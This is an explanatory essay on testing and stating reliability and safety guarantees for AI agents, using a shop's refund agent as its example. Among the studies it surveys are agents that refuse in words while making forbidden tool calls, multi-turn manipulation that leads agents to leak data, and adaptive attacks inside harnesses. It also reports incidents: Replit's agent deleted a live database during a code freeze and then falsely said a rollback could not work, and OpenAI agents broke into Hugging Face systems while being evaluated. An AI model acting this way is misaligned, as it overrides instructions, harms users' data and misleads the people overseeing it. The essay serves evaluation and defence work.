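# Validating reliability, safety and performance guarantees for AI agents in production

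## Agents, operational guarantees and what it means to validate one

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools such as databases, payment services and web browsers, reads the results, and continues until the task is done or it gives up. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, include writing software documentation, sorting documents and helping with insurance claims among the successful uses of agents by companies. A company that puts an agent into production, with customers and money at stake, usually wants some assurance about what it will do. An operational guarantee is a precise form of that assurance, a claim that a stated failure stays within a stated limit for a named version of the agent under stated conditions of use. Validating the guarantee means gathering evidence that the claim holds for the company's intended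 use.

### One refund, step by step

A customer tells an online shop that her headphones arrived broken and asks for her $80 back. The shop's agent calls a tool that checks her identity, looks up the order, fetches the refund policy, calls the payment tool with the amount 80, sends a confirmation email and tells her that the money is on its way. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and resulting changes is one trajectory. (The case loosely follows a sample test in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where the refund may not exceed $100.) *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a sequence of triples, (s₀, a₀, m₀) to (s_T, a_T, m_T). Each triple holds the state of the agent and its surroundings, the action at that step, and a note of the tool, document or handoff behind it.

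The agent's closing message is weak evidence of success, because the model can write the sentence about the money whether or not the payment system has paid the customer her $80. Anthropic makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent told the traveller.

Other code gave the model the policy text, turned its output into a payment call, handled errors and determined when to stop. Engineers call this code the harness, or scaffold. An agentic system is the language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and control code that let it act over several steps.

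The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four harnesses on matched tasks, four times each. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long planning tasks, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 12.67 out of 100 in the harness Pi CLI and 87.00 in Codex CLI. Codex CLI was not the better harness on every benchmark, though. On AgentSkillOS, where the agent has to pick the right skills and hand over a finished file, the same model scored 36.44 in Codex CLI and 93.49 in OpenCode. The harness can also change which model scores higher. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36 to 31 in Codex CLI but lost by 32 to 63 in OpenCode.

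Other work also finds that scores depend on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The effect varies by test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, and the coefficient ranged from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

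Someone who wants to compare models should therefore try each of them in several harnesses. The shop will run only one model in one harness, so it should test that pair in the exact configuration it will use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists model weights, system prompt, decoding settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as part of the assessed configuration.

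An agent's performance also depends on its environment. On VitaBench, which simulates customer services, every configuration that Zhang and colleagues ran did worse on tasks spanning several domains than on tasks within any single one. Similarly, testing the refund agent against a tidy copy of the order database supports claims only about how it performs on tidy databases.

### What the guarantee is about

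When people ask whether an agent is "reliable", they often mean four different things. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts the standard definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Safety means that the system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. An agent that reorders medicines correctly 99,999 times in 100,000 is very reliable, but it is unsafe if the one wrong order is a tenfold overdose that nobody checks. A refund agent that hands every case to a human clerk is about as safe as an agent can be, but it fails every time if its job is to settle refunds.

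Security means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The assistant could have worked without failure in ordinary use and still been vulnerable to this attack.

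Performance is how much useful work the system does, and how quickly and cheaply. A system can be reliable without performing well. Zhang and colleagues tested the model Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI on 400 attempts at multi-day workflows. All 400 ended normally with a result that the evaluator could grade, so the agent was perfectly reliable if failure is defined as a crash, but its average grade was 11.96 out of 100. The opposite case, good performance without reliability, is more common. MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 82% of the software-repair tasks at least once in four tries, but only 63% on an average try.

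NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on testing AI, bases verification on the written specification and validation on the needs of the intended use. Suppose the shop's specification allows refunds for 14 days while its website promises 30. An agent that turns down every refund request on day 20 would pass verification but fail validation. In certification, an independent body examines the evidence and attests that the system meets a named standard, so a certificate can cover no more than the standard does. These terms are not quite settled for AI. A draft specification on verification and validation from ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, went back to committee in October 2025, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) still invited comments on how to define the terms.

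Validation by definition depends on the use, so the company that sells the model cannot do it for the shop. Benthall and Clark doubt that any amount of general performance could validate a specific application, since the model's maker doesn't know the shop's policies, data or customers. Their doubt seems right for the claim as a whole, but a vendor's test results can still support parts of it.

### Demands and the probability of failure

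Reliability is measured by counting demands. A demand is one complete task given to the system, such as one refund request from opening to resolution. The operating domain is the set of tasks, users, tools and conditions within which the guarantee is meant to hold. If the shop starts taking requests in Portuguese and the domain never included Portuguese, the guarantee does not cover those requests. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in use.

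The failure probability per demand is then the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the profile:

p = Σₓ π(x) · F(x)

Here π(x) is the probability of demand x under the profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Zhao gives this formula for dangerous failures of a safety function. It relies on the simplifying assumptions that the configuration stays fixed, the system resets between demands, it always responds to the same demand in the same way, and the oracle (the procedure that decides whether a run counts as a failure) makes no mistakes.

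Take two shops that use the same agent and see only three kinds of request.

| Demand | F(x) | π(x), shop A | π(x), shop B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, ordinary card payment | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Partial refund | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Refund on an order paid partly by gift card | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For shop A, p = 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. For shop B, it is 0.30. Shop B's failure rate is six times shop A's, even though the software is identical.

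Real agents usually fail on some demands of a given kind and succeed on others, so in practice F(x) becomes a probability. If the chances of failure on the three kinds are 1%, 4% and 40%, the overall chance is 0.007 + 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.037 for shop A and 0.136 for shop B. A benchmark with equally many tasks of each kind would report 0.15, which is slightly too high for B and about four times the correct figure for A. Zhao cites a real evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed share of each.

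The number of known bugs is therefore also a poor measure of reliability. Zhao describes a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2.

The formula does not account for attackers. It weights each demand by how often users make it, but an attacker looks for the worst demand and makes it deliberately. A low p under the ordinary profile is therefore no evidence of security.

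### Two kinds of guarantee

Suppose the shop wants to promise that its agent mishandles at most 2% of refund requests and never sends more than $100 in a single payment.

The 2% promise is a statistical guarantee. It bounds how often something happens, and the evidence for it comes from observed runs. It allows some failures, so at 10,000 requests a month, an average of 200 botched refunds is within the limit. Because a finite number of runs can give a misleading failure rate, a full claim must also state a confidence level and the population and version it covers.

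The $100 promise can be an enforced guarantee, which makes an action impossible while its assumptions hold. The payment service rejects any call above $100, whatever the model writes. Formal verification of large models is not generally achievable, as NIST notes in its outline, so builders put the limit around the model instead. Qi and colleagues list permission gates and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can access) among such safeguards. Runtime contracts extend the idea to machine-checked rules on what the agent may do as it runs.

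The guarantee then holds only if the check receives the true amount in the right currency, the agent has no other route to the money, and the agent cannot edit the check. Limiting what the agent can spend "in one go" also doesn't limit the total, because two payments of $100 would each pass a rule that applies to one call at a time.

Enforcement also covers fewer properties. A program can compare a refund amount with 100, but it can't easily tell whether the customer deserved the refund or whether the explanation misled her. For questions like these, a statistical guarantee is usually the best available.

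The cap limits how bad a failure can be, and the 2% bound limits how often one happens. If the shop also enforces a single payment per request, and the only failure that costs money is a wrong payment, the expected loss is at most 0.02 × $100 = $2 per request, or $20,000 a month at 10,000 requests. Without the cap, the 2% bound does not limit the expected loss.

### Where classical software testing stops fitting

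Mirto and colleagues argue that agents need new testing methods because of five mismatches between the assumptions of classical software testing and the way agents behave.

The determinacy mismatch is that a classical test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one, each time, while an agent can take different trajectories from the same starting point. This happens because the model's output is partly random and the available tools can change. Zhang and colleagues found that the best of four runs scored higher than the average of four in all 76 configurations they compared. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to specify how much variation is acceptable.

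Decomposition means testing the parts, then their connections, and inferring that the whole works. This inference can fail for agents because errors build up along the trajectory. In Benthall and Clark's rough calculation, four steps that are each right 90% of the time all succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier one, so an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better. An agent can also fail when every part works correctly, as when the refund agent issues a payment before checking the customer's identity.

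Agent requirements are also harder to specify than classical ones, which are explicit properties of inputs and outputs. "Escalate appropriately" is a sensible instruction for an agent, but nobody can turn it into a complete list of conditions. Even written rules don't cover every case. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected answer.

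The environment mismatch arises because classical tests run against stable stand-ins for outside services, while an agent deals with live services, changing data and people who respond to it. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of autonomous cars, which developers tested on roads full of human drivers. As the number of autonomous cars grows, real roads become less like the ones in the tests.

Finally, classical practice treats correctness as something to establish before release, but an agent can drift afterward as its memory fills, its vendor updates the model, or the work around it changes. A claim that was true at release can therefore stop being true even if the agent never fails a release-time test.

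Mirto and colleagues largely concede that their comparison, which is with simplified, component-focused testing, caricatures classical testing. Engineers of cars and industrial plants have long dealt with timing and changing surroundings, and testers of distributed software with nondeterminism. Mirto and colleagues see a narrower set of problems as new, or much worse, in agents: nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories, plain-language tool descriptions act as contracts that can change silently, and memory makes behaviour depend on history. They also keep most of the older methods. Component tests still suit the parts with stable inputs and outputs, and hazard analysis, fault injection (causing errors deliberately to see how the system responds) and change control remain useful. But these methods alone can't support a claim about whole trajectories.

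The mismatches are the study's own argument, while its empirical part maps the research. The team selected 262 papers published between January 2019 and March 2026 from 4,767 unique records and 49 candidates found by other routes, then sorted them by main concern. Of these, 105 mainly concerned behavioural evaluation (whether the agent does its task competently), 61 safety, 47 multi-agent behaviour, 35 regulation, and 14 whether evidence stays valid over time. Of the 105 behavioural papers, 97 contributed a benchmark or scoring method and none contributed an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence.

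These counts measure how much researchers publish, not how good the work is, because the team did not appraise quality. A single reviewer did all the screening. Half of the records that turned up in only one database came from IEEE Xplore, an engineering library that the team searched with broader terms. Without the papers found only there, the share on regulation drops from 13.4% to 3.9%. The shortage of work on validity over time holds up better, because that category stays the smallest under every alternative count, though it ties with regulation in one. By the reviewers' coding, 175 of the 262 papers studied systems in simulated environments and 54 in real ones, which may matter more to anyone about to deploy an agent.

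## Why tests of prompts and answers do not settle how an agent acts

In many safety tests of language models, a tester sends a prompt, the model writes an answer, and a grader reads it. Unlike tests in a simulated environment, these don't let the model act. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which measure only text. A company choosing a model for its agent will therefore mostly find scores of this kind, and it needs to know how well they predict the agent's actions.

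### What a prompt-level test observes

A prompt-level test covers one input and one text response. Suppose the refund shop gives its model no tools and asks it to refund $900 for an order that doesn't exist. The model replies that it can't do that, and the test passes.

In production, the same request starts a trajectory in which the model may call the payment tool. The payment is a side effect that a later refusal doesn't reverse. The agent also carries state from one step to the next, such as the order it looked up or the customer's earlier claim that a manager had approved the refund.

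A careful test of a single step can also mislead, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a tester writes hundreds of clean order records and asks the model for the refund amount on each, and the model gets 99% right. In production, say, one look-up in ten times out and leaves a partial record, and the model gets only 60% of those refunds right. The step's real success rate is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, so it fails about five times as often as the test suggested. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because an agent's earlier steps help produce the inputs to its later ones, and a prompt test replaces those with inputs the tester chose.

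*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated users could lead tool-using agents into breaking a policy over the course of a conversation. A user might start with a legitimate request to summarise a sales report, move on to individual customers' records, claim a manager's approval, and finally ask the agent to send the data outside the company. GPT-4o broke the policy in 5% of runs when the user had one turn, and in 22% over full conversations, which averaged 14.7 turns across the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 13 models, broke it in 2% of full conversations.

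More turns give an attacker more tries, but that only partly explains why attacks succeed more often in longer conversations. Simulated users who could read GPT-4o's replies succeeded twice as often as users who couldn't (22% against 11%). Some agents also refused at first and complied later, so a test of only the first answer would have passed them. In one set of 16 failed runs, none had failed by turn 4 and half had failed by turn 11, but 16 runs are too few to say much about when such failures happen.

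### Refusing in words and making the call anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark around runs in which an agent's text does not match its actions. It covers six regulated domains (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure), with four or five mock tools in each. Each domain has seven requests that the agent should not carry out, including one with a false claim of authority, one with an invented emergency and one with no trick. Each also has two legitimate requests as controls.

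The two researchers worded each request in two ways, one naming the tool and one stating only the goal, and tested both under three sets of instructions. They ran each combination three times with runtime contracts off, three times with the contracts only monitoring, and three times with the contracts blocking forbidden calls. Across six models, this came to 17,496 runs, of which 17,420 gave usable data. The experiment cost about $120 in fees.

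A program checks every tool call against fixed rules to determine whether it is forbidden, so scoring the same log twice gives the same result. Text patterns detect refusals in the final message. A run counts as a GAP case if it includes at least one forbidden call and its text contains a refusal but no personal data. A run with a forbidden call and personal data in the text counts as a leak instead.

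One set of instructions told the model to verify that an action was authorised before making any call, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The six models still produced 219 GAP cases under these instructions, about one for every twenty harmful requests. A grader who read only the final text would have passed all of them, although the model made one forbidden call in 167 cases and two in the other 52.

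GPT-5.2 showed the widest gap between its text and its tool calls. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, it refused in text in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

The wording of the instructions also greatly affected the calls themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful-request runs in which the model made no forbidden call.

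| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |

The three sets of instructions differ only in a few closing sentences, yet 16 of the 18 pairwise differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A safety score obtained under a vendor's instructions is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is under the shop's instructions. Unexpectedly, DeepSeek V3.2 became safer when encouraged to use tools, because it made fewer calls. The share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%.

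Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead mainly to tool avoidance, not better judgement. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. When it did call a tool, it avoided forbidden calls only 24% of the time, which gives an overall avoidance rate of about 80% (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24). The other five models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 15% of runs with a tool call. The explanation seems a little harsh, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. It would be a fault only if the model also avoided tools on legitimate requests, which a count of forbidden calls can't show.

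Under neutral instructions, blocking forbidden calls cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. The share of runs with an attempted forbidden call did not detectably change for any of the six models, though the comparison could have missed a difference smaller than 10 to 13 points. The design also made a difference unlikely, because the model found out about the block only when the contract rejected a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. A company that adds a silent block should therefore expect attempts to continue, but the result doesn't show that models ignore barriers they know about.

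### The same request in chat and with tools

GAP compares text and calls within a single run, whereas a vendor's prompt-level test usually involves no tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals in plain chat carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign, and arranged them in matched triples that present the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus added pressure. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Twenty fixed rules, one per tool, flagged unsafe calls, such as a patient look-up with the option for protected health data switched on.

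Their main measure is conditioned divergence. It takes the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and gives the share of them that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

Δ = (refused in chat, unsafe call with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). With tools and ordinary wording, 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, so Δ = 150/289 = 0.519. Δ includes only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't improve its score just by refusing more often there.

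Δ ranged from 0.10 to 0.52 across the five models. For comparison, we can also use the published rates to calculate how often each model made an unsafe call on the requests it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat, of 384 | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 of 289 (52%) | 59 of 95 (62%) |
| Mistral-7B | 167 | 48 of 167 (29%) | 88 of 217 (41%) |
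| Llama-3.1-70B | 292 | 67 of 292 (23%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 243 | 32 of 243 (13%) | 34 of 141 (24%) |
| Command-R-7B | 256 | 25 of 256 (10%) | 18 of 128 (14%) |

In every model, refusals in chat were associated with fewer unsafe calls, so the chat test is somewhat informative, though only slightly for Qwen3-14B. Part of the difference in unsafe calls may come from the system prompts rather than the requests. Each model ran under three system prompts, and one with safety reminders could plausibly both increase refusals in chat and reduce unsafe calls.

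The chat scores were even worse for choosing between models. In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-70B refused 76%, but with tools Qwen made unsafe calls on 54% of those requests and Llama on 29%. Command-R-7B's figures were low partly because it called tools less often, on only 40% of benign requests compared with 83% for Llama.

### Attempts, mock tools and wording

Neither study measured harm. GAP's mock tools return data without checking who requested it, and Gupta and colleagues did not execute the calls. In one of their transcripts, Llama-3.1-70B requested sensitive details for a client whose ID was the placeholder text "client_id". The rules flagged the call, although a real database would have returned no matching client.

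An attempt rate is still useful because it measures how often other safeguards are needed. If an agent attempts a forbidden payment on 5% of fraudulent requests and the payment service wrongly allows 1% of those attempts, one in 2,000 fraudulent requests succeeds.

Not every flagged call is clearly a mistake. In most of GAP's domains, any call to a tool described as holding sensitive data counts as forbidden, and the text that is scored is the message the agent writes after all its calls have ended. An agent that looks up a record, realises that the user has no right to it and then refuses would therefore count as a GAP case. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some of the 219 may be like this, though they argue that the query is already a violation. That is a fair position for medical records, but the shop couldn't use the same rule, because its agent has to look up an order before it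 can refuse a refund.

In one case that is harder to excuse, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not execute it, but the log for the same turn contains the search, which included privileged files.

Scoring text automatically also introduces errors. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that a program that extracted agents' decisions from free text overstated the mismatch between decision and action roughly tenfold. With an explicit decision tag, the agents nearly always did what they had stated. GAP's refusal patterns seem to err in the other direction. They matched the labels of a language-model judge (GPT-5.2, one of the six models under test) 97.1% of the time, and 135 of the 140 disagreements were refusals that the patterns had missed. The rules for forbidden calls also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate control runs,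 mostly DeepSeek's.

The most serious weakness of the matched triples is that the wording changes along with the tools. The tool prompts explicitly invoke a tool and the chat prompts never mention one, so the extra unsafe calls might come from the phrasing. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) changed one thing at a time. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in plain chat, then with a system prompt written for an agent but no tools, then with the tools visible but an instruction to answer in words, and finally with an instruction to act.

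The agent prompt alone made little consistent difference. Showing the models the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even without an instruction to act. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 40% when shown the tools, and 10% when also told to act. Refusals by Gemma-4-12B fell much less, from 94% to 85% to 78%.

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that training is the cause, because developers mostly reward models for refusing in text, and models may choose tool calls through partly separate internal processes. Rodríguez and colleagues found some support for this in the models' internal activations. When tools were available, the activations still contained a clear signal that the request was harmful, but that signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. Gupta and colleagues restored an internal refusal signal to its level in chat. In four of their five models, this reversed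 only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his public account, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

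The instruction was clear and the model could read it, but nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent had working access to the production database, so the freeze held only as long as the model followed it. The agent's later messages were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but a rollback worked when he tried it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. These fixes limit what the agent can reach, whatever instructions it receives.

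A prompt-level test could hardly have predicted the deletion, because almost any model would have answered no if asked in chat whether it should delete a live database during a freeze. One incident is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and agents presumably obeyed an unknown number of other users' freezes.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

These models are old by the standards of December 2026. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February, and Gupta and colleagues used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. In a more recent comparison, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work.

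For direct requests, the gap between the model alone and the model inside a harness shrank to almost nothing. The harness DrugAgent raised the share of requests with a harmful answer from 2% to 72% for GPT-5.2, but made no difference for GPT-6-Luna. A gap remained under an adaptive attack, which rewrites the request based on the model's previous answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. The increase was larger for GPT-5.5, from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

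The 2% rate is one success in 50 requests, and Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost. They also scored harmful answers, not tool calls. Still, someone who had attacked GPT-6-Luna without a harness would have seen that single success and concluded that the attack hardly works, which is wrong for most of these harnesses.

OpenAI reports a large improvement in how its models act. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, it built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In realistic browsing and office environments, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

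This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what the agent did. But it compares one model's actions with another's, so it does not show how well a chat score would have predicted either. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in use. The newer models seem much safer, and the gap seems smaller for simple requests. For attacks that adapt, the results on GPT-6-Luna suggest that a smaller gap remains.

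### What prompt-level tests are still good for

Harm can come through the text as well, and a test that counts only tool calls will miss it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that fetches the page. They scored the answer whether or not the model fetched anything:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

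Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, so it ranks as the safest of the seven models by number of calls. But it gave a harmful answer every time it fetched the page, and it gave one from memory in 64.5% of the other cases. Its overall rate of harmful answers is therefore 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645 ≈ 0.67, among the highest of the seven. Anyone reading its answers would have noticed the problem.

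This experiment also found the pattern reported in GAP. When the seven models fetched a page for a harmful request, they wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. Fetching a page does no damage in itself, so this result is weaker evidence about how models handle payments or deletions, where the call causes the harm.

Nawal and colleagues also tested which part of a request most affects whether the agent calls the tool. They replaced either the topic (a controlled substance, for example) or the requested operation (explaining how to produce it) with neutral wording. Neutralising the operation raised the call rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic. The rewrites changed vocabulary as well as meaning, so the figures are rough. But test prompts should probably vary the requested operation as well as the topic.

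Training on text alone can sometimes improve how agents act, too. The same researchers trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign examples, none of which included tool calls. In three models, the rate of tool calls on new harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests. The other four runs failed in various ways, and two of those models stopped calling the tool even for benign requests. Each model was trained only once, so the results are promising but do not establish a reliable method.

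Prompt tests are also cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. Anthropic tests single-turn chat and agentic misuse separately. In the chat tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the bare model as a reference, so that testers can tell whether a weakness comes from the model or appears only in the harness.

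Testing a model on a few hundred written questions about its refund policy costs the shop almost nothing. A model that gets the 30-day rule wrong in this test will probably get it wrong with the payment tool attached, so the shop can reject it early. If the model passes, the shop still has to run the whole agent against a copy of its systems and check which payments the agent made.

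## Stating the guarantee so that it can be tested

Before the shop runs its whole agent on a copy of its systems, it has to decide which results would support the guarantee. No test could refute "our agent handles refunds reliably", because the sentence doesn't define what counts as a failure or how many failures are too many.

### The refund agent

The shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, under a policy that allows refunds for 30 days from delivery. It can pass a request to a human clerk and must do so for refunds above the $100 payment cap.

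Zhao lists ten considerations behind a reliability claim. The first four are the metric, the unit of exposure, failure and its severity, and the oracle. The next four are the random process that produces outcomes, dependence between outcomes, the operational profile, and variation in how users word the same request. The last two are the statistical uncertainty and the version for which the claim holds. Zhao wrote the list for language-model services and leaves full agents to further work. He notes, however, that for an agent the unit may be a whole trajectory, with harmful intermediate actions counted even if the final answer is right.

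### The parts of a claim

A claim starts with the service the customer should get. For the shop, that means deciding each refund request correctly under the refund policy, carrying out the decision in the payment system, and reporting the result truthfully. A failure is any departure from that service, such as paying the wrong amount or announcing a refund that was never sent.

An awkward sentence shouldn't count as much as a misdirected payment, so the shop could sort failures into three classes: minor (a slow or clumsy exchange), serious (a wrong decision that staff can put right) and severe (money lost, or another customer's data disclosed). Zhao's own example claim, for a billing assistant, counts only failures at severity 3 or higher, which include materially wrong advice and falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved.

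The unit of exposure is one request, from the customer's first message until a decision, a handover, an abandonment or a turn limit. If each request takes ten messages, the same failures give a rate of 2% per request but 0.2% per message. The shop should also count a customer's return the next day about the same refund as part of the same request. Otherwise, an agent that gives up the first time and succeeds the second scores 50% on a customer it should have helped straight away.

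The next part of the guarantee is the operating domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows this idea from self-driving cars, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without defining its operating domain, because it has too many possible uses. The shop has to separately estimate the operational profile within the domain.

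The limit applies to the agent's behaviour, while the confidence level describes the strength of the evidence. Zhao's billing claim sets a limit of 2.5% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. In the illustration, testers estimate a failure rate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%. The evidence therefore does not support acceptance, but it also does not prove that the true rate is above 2.5%.

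Finally, the claim includes a version and the conditions under which it expires. Zhao recommends versioning the scoring rules separately from the service, because a stricter grader can raise the measured failure rate of an agent that hasn't changed.

Some of these parts can be machine-readable. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a language for service agreements in which each guarantee has a scope, qualifying conditions and objectives, and each metric has a unit and an uncertainty value.

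### Three claims

The shop makes three claims about release 1.0 of its agent, with the model, instructions, tools and harness fixed. The claims apply to refund requests in English and are made at 95% confidence. They expire after 90 days, or earlier if the shop changes the agent, the refund policy or the scoring rules. The figures are illustrative.

| Claim | A request fails if | Limit | Failures a month at the limit |
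|---|---|---|---|
| Correct resolution | it ends without a correct, completed decision, unless the policy required a handover | 2% | 200 |
| Unauthorised refunds | the agent pays money that the policy doesn't allow | 0.1% | 10 |
| Latency and cost | the agent works for more than 60 seconds, or its fees exceed $0.40 | 5% | 500 |

The third claim implies that the 95th percentile of working time is at most 60 seconds and that the 95th percentile of cost is at most $0.40. It is slightly stricter than two separate percentile claims, which could both hold while 10% of requests missed one target or the other.

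A percentile is safer than an average here. The sample agreement by Jouneaux and Cabot requires the average wait for the first piece of a reply to stay under one second. Suppose the shop used an average too, and its agent took 20 seconds on 9,400 requests and ten minutes on the other 600. The average would be 54.8 seconds, which is within a 60-second limit, but the percentile claim would fail because 6% of requests took ten minutes. The percentile claim doesn't limit how long the slowest 5% can take, so the shop may also want a hard cut-off.

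At 10,000 requests a month, a limit of 0.1% allows an average of ten unauthorised refunds a month, or 120 a year. If failures are independent, an agent exactly at the limit will make more than 15 in about one month out of 20.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of getting through a stated number of future tasks without failure. With independent tasks and a known failure probability p, this is

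R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.001, the chance of no unauthorised refund in 100 requests is about 90%, and the chance of none in a month is about 1 in 22,000. A shop that wanted a 95% chance of a month without one would need p to be about 1 in 195,000.

### Choosing limits from severity and autonomy

One way to set a limit is to start from a tolerable loss. If the shop can accept $1,000 a month in unauthorised refunds, and each one costs at most $100, the limit is 1,000 / (10,000 × 100) = 0.1%. This doesn't work for disclosures of customer data, whose cost has no such cap.

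Human review can relax the limit on the agent itself. If a clerk checked every refund and caught 80% of the bad ones, the agent could propose bad refunds on 0.5% of requests and the shop would still pay them on only 0.1%. But the clerk may start approving refunds without reading them, which would lower the 80% catch rate.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a five-level scale of autonomy, from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch, and calls for stricter controls at each level. The refund agent is at the top level for payments up to $100 and one level lower for larger ones, which a clerk has to approve. It also matters whether an action can be undone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a team can undo, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. A refund falls between the two, since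 the shop can ask for its money back but may not get it.

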